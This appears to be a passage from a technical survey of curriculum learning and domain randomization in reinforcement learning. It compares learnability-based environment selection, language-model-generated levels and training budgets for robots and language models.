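They first examined whether existing regret estimates identify environments the agent sometimes solves. Their main test was JaxNav, a simulation in which a wheeled robot with a laser range finder has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. They collected 2,500 maps, spread evenly over success rates from 0 to 1. Maximum Monte Carlo scores did not correlate with learnability but correlated slightly with the success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but it varied so much that maps the robot had already mastered also received high scores.

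The environments that each method stored for training show the consequence. These figures are averages over the whole of training.

| Environments | Mean learnability | Mean success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Replay buffer, positive value loss | 0.01 | 85% |
| Replay buffer, maximum Monte Carlo | 0.02 | 84% |
| ACCEL's buffer, positive value loss | 0.01 | 94% |
| ACCEL's buffer, maximum Monte Carlo | 0.01 | 97% |
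| Sampling for Learnability, all candidates | 0.01 | 69% |
| Sampling for Learnability, selected | 0.22 | 59% |

The regret-based buffers were thus hardly more learnable than a random sample. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the value function is at fault, rather than regret itself, because a robot that sees little of the map cannot predict its return well. They also scored maps by $1-p$, which is close to true regret when every map is solvable. When they admitted only solvable maps, the resulting policy was the only one to match Sampling for Learnability in JaxNav's single-robot tests. The same score did badly when the program could also choose impossible maps.

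Leaving out environments with a success rate of 0 or 1 accounts for only part of the benefit. Rutherford and colleagues tested a version that left these out and scored all other environments equally. In the two tasks where they tried it, it beat all the regret-based methods but did worse than $p(1-p)$. In JaxNav, a score that peaked at a success rate of 0.6 did best, and one that peaked at 0.99 did poorly.

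### Performance on the worst environments

To measure robustness to rare cases, Rutherford and colleagues ran each policy ten times in each of 10,000 random solvable environments and picked out the few per cent where that policy did worst. They then reran the policy in those environments and reported its success rate in the new runs.

The second set of runs is necessary because some environments look bad only because of bad luck. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) gives an example with 2,000 environments, each of which the agent has a 50% chance of solving. After four episodes in each, the agent's success rate in the worst quarter appears to be 19%.

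With one robot in JaxNav, all the methods, including plain domain randomization, had similar average success rates, but Sampling for Learnability did better on the worst maps. With four robots on the same map, the regret-based methods did not beat domain randomization, while Sampling for Learnability significantly outperformed all of them. In grid mazes, most methods did about equally well on hand-designed tests, and Sampling for Learnability again did better on the worst mazes. This advantage disappeared when the mazes had no more than half the usual number of walls, and domain randomization was then competitive with every curriculum.

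These results support choosing environments by learnability when rare failures matter, but domain randomization can be good enough when the environments are easy. The test environments came from the same random generators as the training environments, so the experiment measures robustness only to rare cases within the training range. The extra runs in step 1 added little time because the simulator ran thousands of maps in parallel.

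### Building easier versions of hard tasks

Sampling for Learnability can select only environments that the random generator produces. In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026) had a language model write new environments as code. Their agent played Craftax, a survival game in which players must gather materials and make tools and armour before they can fight on the lower floors.

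The program looks for a stored level that the agent solves at least half the time and whose existing variants, if any, the agent solves less than a quarter of the time. Among these, it favours levels with high learnability. The language model receives a description of the chosen level and the agent's success rates, then writes a new variant. It can place resources near the agent, change its starting equipment, alter the rules of combat or set a different goal. In one early level, the agent learned to make iron armour with workstations already built and extra resources nearby. Once the agent did well there, the language model wrote a variant without this help and with a longer list of goals.

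After two billion training steps, Mitsides and colleagues tested the agents in 1,024 unseen worlds of the ordinary game. Their agent had a mean return of 48.55. The best alternative, with 41.59, was an agent trained on fresh random worlds without a curriculum. Sampling for Learnability and prioritized replay did no better than this baseline. Both methods could select only the random seed, which sets the terrain but does not change which skills the game requires first.

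| Task in the ordinary game | Success with generated levels | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Make iron armour | 47% | 15% |
| Enter the second floor | 32% | 9% |
| Defeat a gnome warrior | 15% | 0% |
| Defeat a gnome archer | 11% | 0% |

Removing parts of the method lowered the mean return. It fell to 42.82 when the language model could set goals but not change the world or its rules, and to 41.12 without information about the agent's performance or the level to build on. Choosing the level to build on at random lowered it much less, to 46.44, but success against gnome warriors fell to 0.6%. Selection by learnability therefore mattered most for the latest skills, and only when combined with a way to create suitable levels.

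*Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Chen, 2026) presents PATH, a method that produces environments of intermediate difficulty without calculating learnability. A designer must specify which changes make an environment harder. In a maze task, each path starts with an empty room, and the program adds one to five blocks whenever the agent's mean return reaches a threshold. If the agent fails to reach the threshold after a set number of tries, the program abandons the path and starts another. In a second stage, PATH trains the agent more on paths with a high positive value loss.

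PATH agents solved 99.4% of 1,000 random mazes, compared with 95.0% for domain randomization and just under 98% for robust replay and ACCEL. On ten difficult hand-made mazes, PATH averaged 98%, compared with around 80% for replay and ACCEL. The second stage never began in the maze experiment, so PATH's results there did not depend on regret estimates. With a simulated two-legged walker on 1,000 random terrains, PATH solved 11%, ACCEL 4%, replay 2% and domain randomization 1%. Liu and Chen did not include Sampling for Learnability, so these experiments do not test whether a known order of difficulty works better than measuring success rates.

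### The same rule for language models

Developers of language models face a similar choice when they train on questions with answers that a program can check, such as maths problems. In group-relative methods, the model produces $G$ answers to a question, and training strengthens or weakens each answer according to its advantage:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

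Here $R_i$ is the reward for answer $i$. If every answer gets the same reward, all the numerators are 0 and the question produces no update. If the model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, this happens with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$.

| Success rate | No update with 8 answers | No update with 16 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.003% |
| 0.9 | 43% | 19% |
| 0.05 | 66% | 44% |

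*DAPO* (2025) introduced a remedy called dynamic sampling, which discards every question whose answers are all correct or all wrong and draws more questions until the batch is full. With 8 answers per question, it would have to try about 1.8 questions for every one it kept at a success rate of 0.9, and about three at a success rate of 0.05.

Foster and colleagues rank questions instead of only filtering them. For each batch, they draw four times as many questions as they need, collect eight answers to each, and train on the questions with the highest learnability. They tested this with three learning algorithms on small models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The saving in the table compares the training steps each version needed to reach the best accuracy achieved without selection.

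| Algorithm and training questions | Test accuracy without selection | Test accuracy with selection | Saving in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, competition maths | 19.1% | 21.8% | 2.5 times |
| PPO, school maths | 51.1% | 53.2% | 1.9 times |
| VinePPO, competition maths | 22.8% | 24.9% | 3.2 times |
| VinePPO, school maths | 53.2% | 55.9% | 3.3 times |
| GRPO, mixed maths | 35.5% | 37.1% | 1.5 times |

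With PPO, selection required about four times as many answers, but producing answers was a small part of the work. The time per training step rose from 220 to 280 seconds, so needing 2.5 times fewer steps cut the total time roughly in half. VinePPO already produces many answers per question, and its time per step rose only from 2,000 to 2,050 seconds.

GRPO usually divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which weakens the theoretical case for ranking questions by $p(1-p)$. If one answer in eight is correct, its advantage is about 2.6, compared with 1 for each correct answer when four are correct. Foster and colleagues show that dividing by the standard deviation removes the link between learnability and the expected size of the gradient. A developer who does this would still benefit from avoiding questions that produce no update.

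Some experiments found little or no benefit. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) tested dynamic sampling with eight answers per question. Dynamic sampling raised the quantity the algorithm optimizes and the amount of computation, but not accuracy on the task. Foster and colleagues took a model that had already had extensive reinforcement learning and trained it further on questions that still had high learnability, but it barely improved.

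A fixed collection also runs short of learnable questions. In the school maths experiments, the program had trouble finding enough of them as accuracy on the training questions approached 95%. *Frontier Learning* (2026) instead generates puzzle, maths and graph problems during training. It uses an estimate of regret to identify generator settings that produce questions at the edge of the model's ability, then stores those settings and makes random changes to them. Across five tasks and three families of models, it outperformed a fixed set of questions, domain randomization and methods that adapt how often they use existing questions. The gain was largest in long training runs, such as 71.8 against 33.3 on a task called DICE.

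### Environments the agent never solves

Learnability is 0 in any environment that the agent never solves, whether the environment is impossible or just too hard. The mouse from the previous section that always runs to the corner never finds cheese anywhere else. The levels that could correct its goal therefore have a learnability of 0, although its regret in them is close to 1. Occasional success may still leave the score low. An environment with a success rate of 0.05 scores 0.0475, about half as much as one that the agent solves 90% of the time.

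Estimating learnability from a few attempts makes the problem worse. If the agent solves an environment 5% of the time, there is about a two-thirds chance that it will fail all eight attempts, and the program will then record a learnability of 0. As with replay, a rare environment also has to appear among the random candidates before the program can score it.

*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) makes the same objection to *DAPO*. With a fixed number of answers per question, most difficult questions drop out of training, which then concentrates on a narrow band of medium difficulty. *Reinforce-Ada* varies the number of answers so that hard questions get more attempts. A question with a success rate of 0.05 needs 45 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success, while one with a rate of 0.001 needs about 2,300. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) instead increases the advantage of rare correct answers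 to hard questions, so that each one has a larger effect on training. Neither method helps if the model never produces a correct answer.

Another reply is that the agent may later learn to solve environments it now always fails. An agent that learns to turn one corner reliably may start to succeed in mazes with two, and Sampling for Learnability would detect this the next time it tested such a maze. The default method also trains on random environments half the time, so it does not entirely exclude unsolved ones. But progress from easy environments to hard ones depends on the generator producing enough of intermediate difficulty.

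The Craftax results are the best evidence that a program can create the intermediate steps itself. Mitsides and colleagues started from fights that no other method's agent ever won, and their agent came to win 11–15% of the time. This method requires someone to build an interface through which the language model can change the simulator, and to have some idea of which hard task to work towards. It would still not prepare the agent for a rare failure that no designer has thought of and no generated level resembles.

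Learnability can also be high where there is nothing to learn. Foster and colleagues give the example of asking a model to guess the result of a coin flip. Its success rate stays at 0.5, so the question always gets the maximum learnability score. Mitsides and colleagues suggest adding a measure of learning progress, the change in success rate over time, which would average zero for the coin.

### Learning faster and coping with the unfamiliar

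An agent can master its training environments sooner without getting better at handling others. Gilewicz and colleagues distinguished these two outcomes when they compared 14 training methods on five simulated four-legged robots. Eight parameters, such as stair height and gap width, described the terrain. Each method trained five policies per robot with the same number of simulation steps. The tests used random terrain at a quarter of full difficulty and seven families of regular terrain, such as staircases, trenches and waves. No method trained on these seven families, although the random terrain had its own stairs, slopes and gaps.

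The table gives success rates for two of the robots. The terrain curriculum moves a robot to more difficult terrain when it succeeds and to easier terrain when it falls well short.

| Training method | Go1, random | Go1, held-out | Barkour, random | Barkour, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization at full difficulty | 34.9% | 30.2% | 20.9% | 22.3% |
| Domain randomization at a tenth of full difficulty | 61.6% | 38.6% | 59.5% | 28.3% |
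| Terrain curriculum | 62.3% | 45.8% | 60.1% | 42.8% |
| Robust replay, positive value loss | 45.9% | 38.3% | 33.5% | 37.0% |
| Robust replay, learnability | 45.1% | 40.5% | 31.1% | 45.2% |

On random terrain, domain randomization over easy ground did as well as the terrain curriculum and much better than either replay method. Much of the apparent benefit of a curriculum may therefore come from not starting with ground that is too hard. On held-out terrain, however, domain randomization over easy ground fell behind the terrain curriculum by 7 points on the Go1 and 14 on the Barkour.

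The two replay methods differ only in their score, so comparing them tests learnability directly. Replacing positive value loss with learnability raised success on held-out terrain for all five robots, by 0.7 to 8.2 points, but slightly lowered success on random terrain for four of them. The same replacement in a version of ACCEL lowered success on held-out terrain for four of the five. Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, and the replay method with learnability scores does not rebuild its buffer the way Sampling for Learnability does. Still, the benchmark gives little evidence that learnability is the best score in general.

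It also tested learning progress, the proposed answer to the coin problem. In ACCEL, scoring environments by learning progress instead of positive value loss raised the Go1's success on random terrain from 53.7% to 64.0% but lowered it on held-out terrain from 45.1% to 40.4%. On three of the five robots, the best method on random terrain was not the best on held-out terrain. All these tests were in simulation. On three robots, no method solved more than 5% of random terrain at full difficulty.

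Foster and colleagues found a similar separation in language models. Selection raised accuracy on training questions sooner, but the ratio between training and test accuracy did not change. On school maths, the model answered nearly 95% of training questions correctly and fewer than 60% of test questions. Selection did improve results on two collections of unfamiliar college-level and olympiad questions, whether the model trained with PPO or VinePPO, and on competition or school maths.

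For agents that use software tools, the clearest evidence of transfer to an unfamiliar kind of variation comes from randomization without a curriculum. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) altered tool-use tasks in 22 ways, based on failures reported in practice or in earlier research. The changes included typing errors, a second tool with the same name, misleading tool descriptions, and a first tool call that failed with a timeout or other error. Across 21 models, typing errors and rewordings lowered accuracy by less than 5%, misleading descriptions by roughly 40% and failed calls by roughly 30%.

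Zhou and colleagues then retrained a model with 3 billion parameters, using the same code and settings as an existing version but replacing its 4,000 unaltered examples with 3,984 altered ones. The examples covered 16 kinds of alteration, drawn uniformly, and none contained a failed call. Accuracy on unaltered tasks stayed at about 64%. The new version closed about 27% of the accuracy gap for misleading descriptions, and about the same share for failed calls. If failed calls had lowered accuracy from 64% to 45%, for example, closing 27% of the gap would raise it to about 50%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that training on misleading inputs made the model more likely to retry. The test covered only a single error at the first call, so it does not show how the model would perform when a tool keeps failing.

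## How much simulation do these methods consume?

Training a single policy has taken anywhere from a few weeks of simulated time to about 13,000 years. Both the task and the amount of variation in training contribute to that difference.

### Why variation is expensive

The number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of parameters. With 5 values for each of 10 parameters, there are $5^{10}$ = 9,765,625 combinations, and an eleventh parameter raises the number to almost 49 million.

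Training an agent on rare environments takes many episodes if environments are drawn at random. If an environment comes up once in a thousand episodes and the agent needs 10,000 episodes of practice in it, training takes about 10 million episodes, nearly all of them in other environments.

Variation also makes it harder to tell which actions were good. Let $R$ be the return of an episode and $c$ its context. The variance of the return has two parts:

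$$\text{Var}(R) = \mathbb{E}_c\left[\text{Var}(R \mid c)\right] + \text{Var}_c\left(\mathbb{E}[R \mid c]\right)$$

When each episode runs in a randomly chosen environment, the variance of the return is the average variance within an environment plus the variance of the average return between environments. Suppose returns in any one environment have a standard deviation of 2, and the average returns of different environments have a standard deviation of 4. The total variance is then 4 + 16 = 20, compared with 4 in a single environment, so estimating the average return equally well takes five times as many episodes. The same formula applies to each component of the gradient, which is the direction in which the learning algorithm changes the policy's weights.

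Part of this noise is avoidable. A return of 4 may be excellent on ice and poor on carpet, and an algorithm that compares both with one overall average will reinforce the wrong behaviour. Peng and colleagues therefore gave the true environment parameters to the network that predicts returns during training, but not to the policy. The prediction network doesn't have to run on the robot, so it can use information that is only available in a simulator. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, OpenAI similarly gave the prediction network the exact positions and velocities of everything in the simulation, while giving the policy noisy measurements.

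A policy that has to cope with more environments may also need a larger network. For the cube project, OpenAI doubled both hidden layers of its earlier hand policy, to 2,048 and 1,024 units, which roughly quadruples the connections between them. The task and the randomization changed at the same time, so the increase isn't clearly due to randomization. Wider randomization ranges do take longer to learn, as OpenAI found when it trained policies from scratch on fixed ranges.

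### Why training can skip most combinations

A designer doesn't need to cover all 9,765,625 combinations. The exponential growth that Muratore and colleagues warn of applies to a program that must visit every combination. With random draws, the error in an estimated average return is typically $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the returns and $n$ is the number of episodes. This formula doesn't include the number of parameters, so adding a parameter increases the episodes needed for a given accuracy only if it makes the returns vary more.

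The policy must act well under combinations of parameter values it never met in training, and it often can because it generalizes between nearby ones. Peng and colleagues randomized 95 parameters and trained on about a million episodes. If each parameter's range is split into a lower and an upper half, just 20 parameters give $2^{20}$, or about a million, combinations, so a million episodes would meet each one about once. With 95 parameters, training could cover only a tiny fraction of the combinations, yet the policy still transferred to the real arm.

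Many parameters probably have little effect on the best action. If only five of them matter and each needs five values, there are 3,125 relevant combinations, and each comes up about 320 times in a million episodes. This reasoning is weakest where a small change in one parameter requires a completely different movement, as when a foot starts to slip. Random sampling also does nothing to ensure that the agent gets enough practice on a combination that is both rare and unlike its neighbours.

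### From 46 days to 13,000 years

Training budgets are easy to misread because they mix simulated time, wall-clock time, and the amount of hardware used.

Peng and colleagues used about 100 million time steps for each policy, which took about 8 hours to simulate on 100 processor cores. Each step lasts 40 milliseconds plus a small random delay, so each policy trained on slightly more than 46 days of simulated pushing. Together the cores ran about 140 times as fast as real time, or about 1.4 times per core, so nearly all of the speed came from running many simulations at once.

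Peng and colleagues also got more out of each episode with hindsight experience replay. Their reward only indicated whether the puck was at the target, so the program could learn little from an episode in which the puck missed. With hindsight experience replay, the program could treat the place where the puck ended up as the target, which made the episode an example of success with no additional simulation.

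The Rubik's cube policy needed roughly 13,000 years of experience, about 100,000 times as much as the puck policy. OpenAI trained it for several months on 64 GPUs and 920 machines with 32 cores each, or 29,440 cores in all. If "several months" means four, each core again ran at about 1.3 times real time. OpenAI therefore gathered more experience by using more cores for longer, since its simulator was not much faster per core.

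The 13,000 years of simulation cover months of development, not a single uninterrupted training run. During those months, OpenAI improved the simulator, changed the curriculum algorithm, tuned the learning settings and altered the network. It rarely restarted training from scratch, because that would have lost weeks or months of progress. When the network changed, the new one first learned to imitate the old one and then continued training. A team that started with the final design might need much less simulation, but the long training history may also have helped the policy.

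The same project's experiments with a block give a better-defined figure. The 13.8-day runs that compared automatic with manual ranges ran at a quarter of OpenAI's usual scale for the block, which was 32 GPUs and 12,800 cores. A quarter of that would be 8 GPUs and 3,200 cores, or about a million core-hours per policy, compared with 800 for the puck.

Randomization is only one reason that training can take this much simulation. OpenAI compares its Rubik's cube system with OpenAI Five, its system for playing the video game Dota 2, which used about 40,000 years of experience even though it had no gap between simulation and reality to cross.

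### Thousands of robots on one GPU

In older systems, CPUs simulated the physics while GPUs trained the network, so data had to move between them. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that this transfer can take up to 50 times as long as the GPU's computation. They used NVIDIA's Isaac Gym simulator, which keeps the physics, rewards and training on the same GPU.

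"Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning" reports training a four-legged ANYmal robot to walk on flat ground in under four minutes, using thousands of simulated robots on a single workstation GPU. Training a policy for slopes, stairs and obstacles took 20 minutes, and the team then ran its policies on the real robot. Earlier policies for uneven ground had taken 12 hours to train for a robot that could not perceive the terrain and 82 to 120 hours for robots that could.

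Simulated experience did not shrink in the same way. Rudin and colleagues trained for 1,500 policy updates and tested batches of 49,152, 98,304 and 196,608 steps per update. Each step lasts 0.02 seconds, so a training run contains between 17 and 68 days of simulated walking, about as much experience as the puck policy had.

| Policy | Simulated time | Training time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a puck (2017) | about 46 days | 8 hours | 100 cores |
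| Rubik's cube (2019) | about 13,000 years | several months | 64 GPUs and 29,440 cores |
| Walking on uneven ground (2021) | about 17 to 68 days | 20 minutes | 1 GPU |

The puck and walking-robot results suggest that parallel simulation has made experience faster to generate, not that policies need less of it. The table does not show that a cube policy could now train in 20 minutes. Rudin and colleagues also randomized far less than OpenAI. They drew each robot's friction coefficient from the range 0.5 to 1.25, added sensor noise based on measurements of the real robot, and pushed the robot every 10 seconds. They modeled the motors with a neural network instead of relying on random variation to cover the error.

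Time-step counts would be a poor substitute for these columns because steps differ in length. For the cube policy, which chose an action every 0.08 seconds, 100 million steps would be 93 days of simulated time, compared with 46 days for the puck and 23 for the walking robot. Step counts also depend on when researchers consider the task learned. The abstract of *Towards Space-Based Environmentally-Adaptive Robotic Grasping* (Askianakis and Artemov, 2026) reports 95% success at simulated grasping in less than a million steps, while the main text gives about 8.5 million for "sustained" success.

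#### How far parallel simulation can go

Adding robots eventually stops helping, because with a fixed batch size, each robot takes fewer steps between updates. In a batch of 98,304 steps, 2,048 robots take 48 steps each, but 16,384 robots take only 6. Rudin and colleagues found that learning suffered when each robot took fewer than about 25 consecutive steps, or half a second of walking, because the algorithm needs a long enough sequence to learn what an action leads to. A larger batch allows more steps per robot but makes each update take longer.

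Too few robots also made the policy slightly worse. Consecutive steps of one robot are similar, so a batch from a few robots contains less variety. This matters especially for domain randomization, because if each robot has its own friction coefficient, a batch from 2,048 robots has 2,048 friction values, while a batch of the same size from 128 robots has only 128.

Simulating the robots together also restricts what can vary. All the robots had to share one terrain, which the program could not easily rebuild when a robot started a new episode. Rudin and colleagues therefore laid out every type and difficulty of terrain in adjacent squares in advance and moved robots between them.

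Simulating thousands of robots at once has since become common. Aljalbout and colleagues describe it as a standard feature of modern simulators and include it in their general recipe for transfer to real robots. They credit it with major advances in walking, agile flight and object handling.

### What remains expensive

Training on camera images takes extra computation to render them. OpenAI's network for estimating the cube's position trained on 8 GPUs, while another 16 rendered its images, which were only 200 by 200 pixels. OpenAI limited the amount of rendering by separating vision from control. The control policy received positions and angles as numbers, so its 13,000 years of experience required no images. At 0.08 seconds per action, that experience contains about 5 trillion steps, and a policy that worked directly from the three cameras would have needed three images for each step.

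Rudin and colleagues' walking robots also used no images. They sensed the ground through 108 height measurements around the body, which can be taken directly from the simulator's terrain data.

Handling objects requires detailed simulation of contact. OpenAI's simulated cube has 26 solid pieces connected by 66 joints, and the pieces press on each other as well as on the fingers. The simulation uses 170 numbers to describe the positions of everything in the cube task, compared with 38 for the block. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, simulators usually simplify contact to save time, for instance by treating it as happening at single points, which can produce unstable grasps or unrealistic motion. More accurate calculation generally takes longer. Peng's simulator computed the physics 20 times for each action of the policy, and halving its time step would roughly double that work.

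Soft objects are even harder to simulate. A rigid block's position and orientation can be described with six numbers, but a simulator that represents a soft block as a 10 × 10 × 10 grid of separately moving points has to track 3,000 numbers. Aljalbout and colleagues list deformation, contact and realistic images among the unsolved problems in simulation. For tasks that involve these problems, a designer may have to choose between a fast simulator that is wrong in important ways and an accurate one that is too slow for wide randomization.

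### What a curriculum adds and saves

A curriculum has to measure the agent's performance, and the amount of simulation this takes varies enormously between methods. OpenAI's automatic domain randomization collects 240 results at a boundary before deciding whether to move it, and each move is only 0.02 units. With 40 parameters there are 80 boundaries, so testing each one once takes 19,200 episodes. Moving every boundary outward by one unit takes at least 50 successful tests per boundary, or 960,000 episodes in total.

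Most of this simulation is not wasted, because the control policy also learned from these episodes. For the vision network, OpenAI used the test images only for testing, since new ones were easy to generate.

Other methods run simulations from which the agent never learns directly. Before every 50 policy updates, the learnability method of Rutherford and colleagues tries 5,000 environments for 2,000 steps each, or 10 million steps in total. That is a tenth of the steps in Peng's whole training run, although parallel simulation makes them quick to run. In PAIRED, a second agent also attempts every maze, so the method uses roughly twice as many episodes per maze as training a single agent.

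Storing environments takes very little space because the program can rebuild each one from its parameters. A thousand contexts with 95 parameters each fit into about 400 kilobytes.

The terrain curriculum of Rudin and colleagues needs no test episodes, because it uses the distance each robot walks in ordinary training to set the difficulty. The height of stair steps, for example, increases from 5 cm to 20 cm. A robot that masters the hardest level returns to a random one, so that it keeps practising the others. After 500 updates, the robots could cross slopes and walk down stairs, and after 1,000 they had reached the hardest level of every terrain. Rudin and colleagues say that starting on easier terrain is essential and that their curriculum adds almost no computation.

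A more elaborate curriculum saves simulation only if it speeds up learning enough to offset the simulation it adds. If half of all episodes are tests that teach the agent nothing, the curriculum has to cut the number of training episodes by more than half. Selection by learnability achieved such a net saving for language models. In robotics, a fair comparison has to count every simulated step, including those of adversaries and test runs, not just the policy's updates.

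### Engineers' time

Computing budgets omit human labour. OpenAI spent months adjusting the randomization for its earlier block policy by hand. The automatic method removed much of that work, but the cube paper still has 18 authors, who modelled the tendons in the fingers, calibrated the simulated joints against the real hand and built a cube with its own sensors.

Randomization can also save labour, because a designer who trains on wide ranges can measure the robot less precisely. Peng and colleagues did little calibration, and in effect got some of their agent's robustness from 800 core-hours of computation instead of an engineer's measurements.

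The longer a training run takes, the more time each mistake wastes. The last step in Aljalbout and colleagues' recipe is to test the policy on the real robot, adjust the simulator and train again. Ten rounds would take 20 weeks of computing with 14-day training runs, but three hours and 20 minutes with 20-minute runs. Rudin and colleagues make the same point about learning settings, which engineers usually tune by training repeatedly.

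Research also takes more computing than training the final policy. To compare four kinds of policy, Peng and colleagues trained each one four times from different random starting weights. At 8 hours per run, those 16 runs would occupy the 100 cores for more than five days.

### Training on one variation instead

When only appearances vary, the agent may not have to practise in every variation. Slaoui, Clements and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning*, train the agent in a single version of the environment and penalize the network for reacting to changes that should not matter. The network minimizes

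$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{RL}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{s}\, \mathbb{E}_{\phi} \left\lVert f_\theta(s) - f_\theta(\phi(s)) \right\rVert^2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{RL}$ is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, $s$ is an image the agent sees, and $\phi(s)$ is the same scene with a change such as a different background colour. The function $f_\theta$ gives the output of the network's last hidden layer, which serves as its internal description of the scene. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If two units in that layer have the values 0.8 and 0.1 on a white background and 0.5 and 0.5 on a green one, the squared difference is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. Training pushes this number towards zero, so the rest of the network receives nearly the same description whatever the colour.

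Slaoui and colleagues justify the penalty with a bound. Let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be the policy's expected returns under two colourings, $d$ the largest difference between the images of any one scene, and $r_{\max}$ the largest possible reward per step, positive or negative. If the probabilities of the policy's actions change by at most $K$ times the difference between two images, then

$$|\eta_1 - \eta_2| \;\leq\; \frac{2\, r_{\max} K}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, d$$

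A policy that reacts less to colour has a smaller $K$, which lowers the bound on the difference in return. The bound is loose in practice. With rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, it is useful only if $Kd$ is below 0.01, meaning that a change of colour must shift the action probabilities by less than one percentage point.

Slaoui and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated cart that balances a pole in front of a coloured background, with ten training runs per agent. The penalized agent learned about as fast as one trained only on a white background, and scored consistently well on other colours. An agent trained with domain randomization learned more slowly when the backgrounds covered an eighth of all possible colours, and finished with a worse result when they covered half. All the agents trained for the same number of steps, so the randomized one might have caught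 up with more training.

In a car-racing game where the background could take any colour, agents trained with domain randomization failed to learn the task. So did agents trained with a variant that used only the colours where they scored below average. Agents trained with a penalty learned to drive and kept their skill on other backgrounds, and the stronger of two penalties worked better. Dropout and weight decay, two standard remedies for overfitting, helped little or not at all with unfamiliar colours.

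The method saves episodes but adds computation, because the program has to produce a second version of its training images and pass both versions through the network. Recolouring a background is easy, but redrawing a detailed scene under new lights would bring back much of the rendering that the method saves. The designer must still specify which changes to ignore, so the method doesn't protect against visual differences nobody anticipated. Slaoui and colleagues tested it on two simple games, with five or ten training runs per agent, but not on a real robot.

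It also does not work for randomized physics, because the policy has to respond to the differences. A penalty that made the network represent heavy and light boxes identically would remove the information the policy needs to choose between pushes.

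## What does an agent lose by not knowing which environment it is in?

In standard domain randomization, the policy is context-blind. The training program draws a box's mass, for example, at the start of an episode but doesn't pass the value to the policy, because nobody could supply it on the real robot.

Biedenkapp gives an extreme example of this loss, similar to the earlier one with two buttons. The context and the action are each 0 or 1, and the state looks the same in both contexts. The reward is 1 if the action differs from the context and 0 otherwise. If the contexts are equally likely, any policy that can't see the context averages 0.5 on a single choice, while one that can see it can get 1 every time.

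*Contextualize Me* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2022) shows that any two contexts either share an optimal policy or have at least one state where the best action depends on the context. If the best policy for one context is also optimal in every state that occurs in both, adding the best actions for the remaining states makes it optimal in both contexts. If not, a policy that receives only the state must choose wrongly in one of the contexts.

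The conflict disappears if the observations reveal the context, as when a camera image shows how long a pole is. Benjamins and colleagues do not consider this a reliable solution. Some contexts do not affect the physics. Biedenkapp gives the example of a self-driving car that leaves the German Autobahn, which has no general speed limit, for a neighbouring country that has one. The right speed changes at the border, though the road surface may be identical on both sides.

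### The value of knowing the context

The value of knowing the context is the average of the best returns in each context, minus the best average return of any single context-blind policy:

$$\text{Value} = \mathbb{E}_c\left[V_c^{*}\right] - \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_c\left[V_c^{\pi}\right]$$

$V_c^{\pi}$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in context $c$, and $V_c^{*}$ is the best return attainable there. Since $V_c^{\pi} \leq V_c^{*}$ in every context, no policy's average return can exceed the average of the best returns, so the value of knowing the context is never negative. It is zero only if one policy is optimal in every context that can occur.

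Benjamins and colleagues use a related quantity, the optimality gap, which is a policy's average regret over the contexts. The value of knowing the context is the smallest optimality gap a context-blind policy can have, and a badly trained policy has a larger gap.

In an invented example, a robot crosses ground that is dry 90% of the time and wet otherwise. It has to choose between going fast and going slow before it can tell whether the ground is wet.

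| Policy | Return when dry | Return when wet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | −20 | 7 |
| Slow | 6 | 5 | 5.9 |
| Informed (fast when dry, slow when wet) | 10 | 5 | 9.5 |

Without the context, the robot does best by going fast every time, which earns an average of 7 per episode. That is 2.5 less than it would earn if it knew the context. The whole loss comes from wet ground, where it earns −20 instead of 5.

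The agent's loss in average return depends on how often the ground is wet. It loses only 0.25 if the ground is wet 1% of the time, because going fast is nearly always right, and 0.4 if the ground is wet 90% of the time, because going slow is. The loss peaks at about 3.4 when the ground is wet 14% of the time, where the fast and slow policies have the same average return.

An imperfect sensor can recover much of this loss. Suppose a sensor identifies the ground correctly 90% of the time, whether it is dry or wet. A robot that goes fast when the sensor indicates dry and slow when it indicates wet averages 8.89, which recovers about three quarters of the 2.5 lost.

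The robot also doesn't need to know everything about the context. If the ground can be wet or oily and the robot should go slowly on both, it gains nothing by telling water from oil. Gu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Observations Meet Actions*, distinguish two standards for a summary of what an agent has observed. The summary is "observation sufficient" if it keeps all the information about the context that the observations contain. It is "control sufficient" if a policy that receives it can get as much reward as one that receives the true context. A summary that doesn't distinguish water from oil can be control sufficient without being observation sufficient.

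### When a curriculum changes the odds

A curriculum can make context-blindness more expensive by changing how often the agent meets each context. Suppose it selects hard environments so often that half of training takes place on wet ground. Going fast then averages −5 in training and going slow averages 5.5, so the robot learns to go slow. After deployment, where the ground is wet only 10% of the time, it earns 5.9 instead of 7. Any share of wet ground above about 14% in training has the same effect. (Training for the worst case would also select the slow policy, whatever the odds.)

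*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* calls this mismatch curriculum-induced covariate shift and works out when it does harm. Let $h$ be the history of everything the agent has observed and done so far in an episode. The expected return of policy $\pi$ from that point on is proportional to

$$\sum_c p(c)\; P(h \mid c)\; V_c^{\pi}(h)$$

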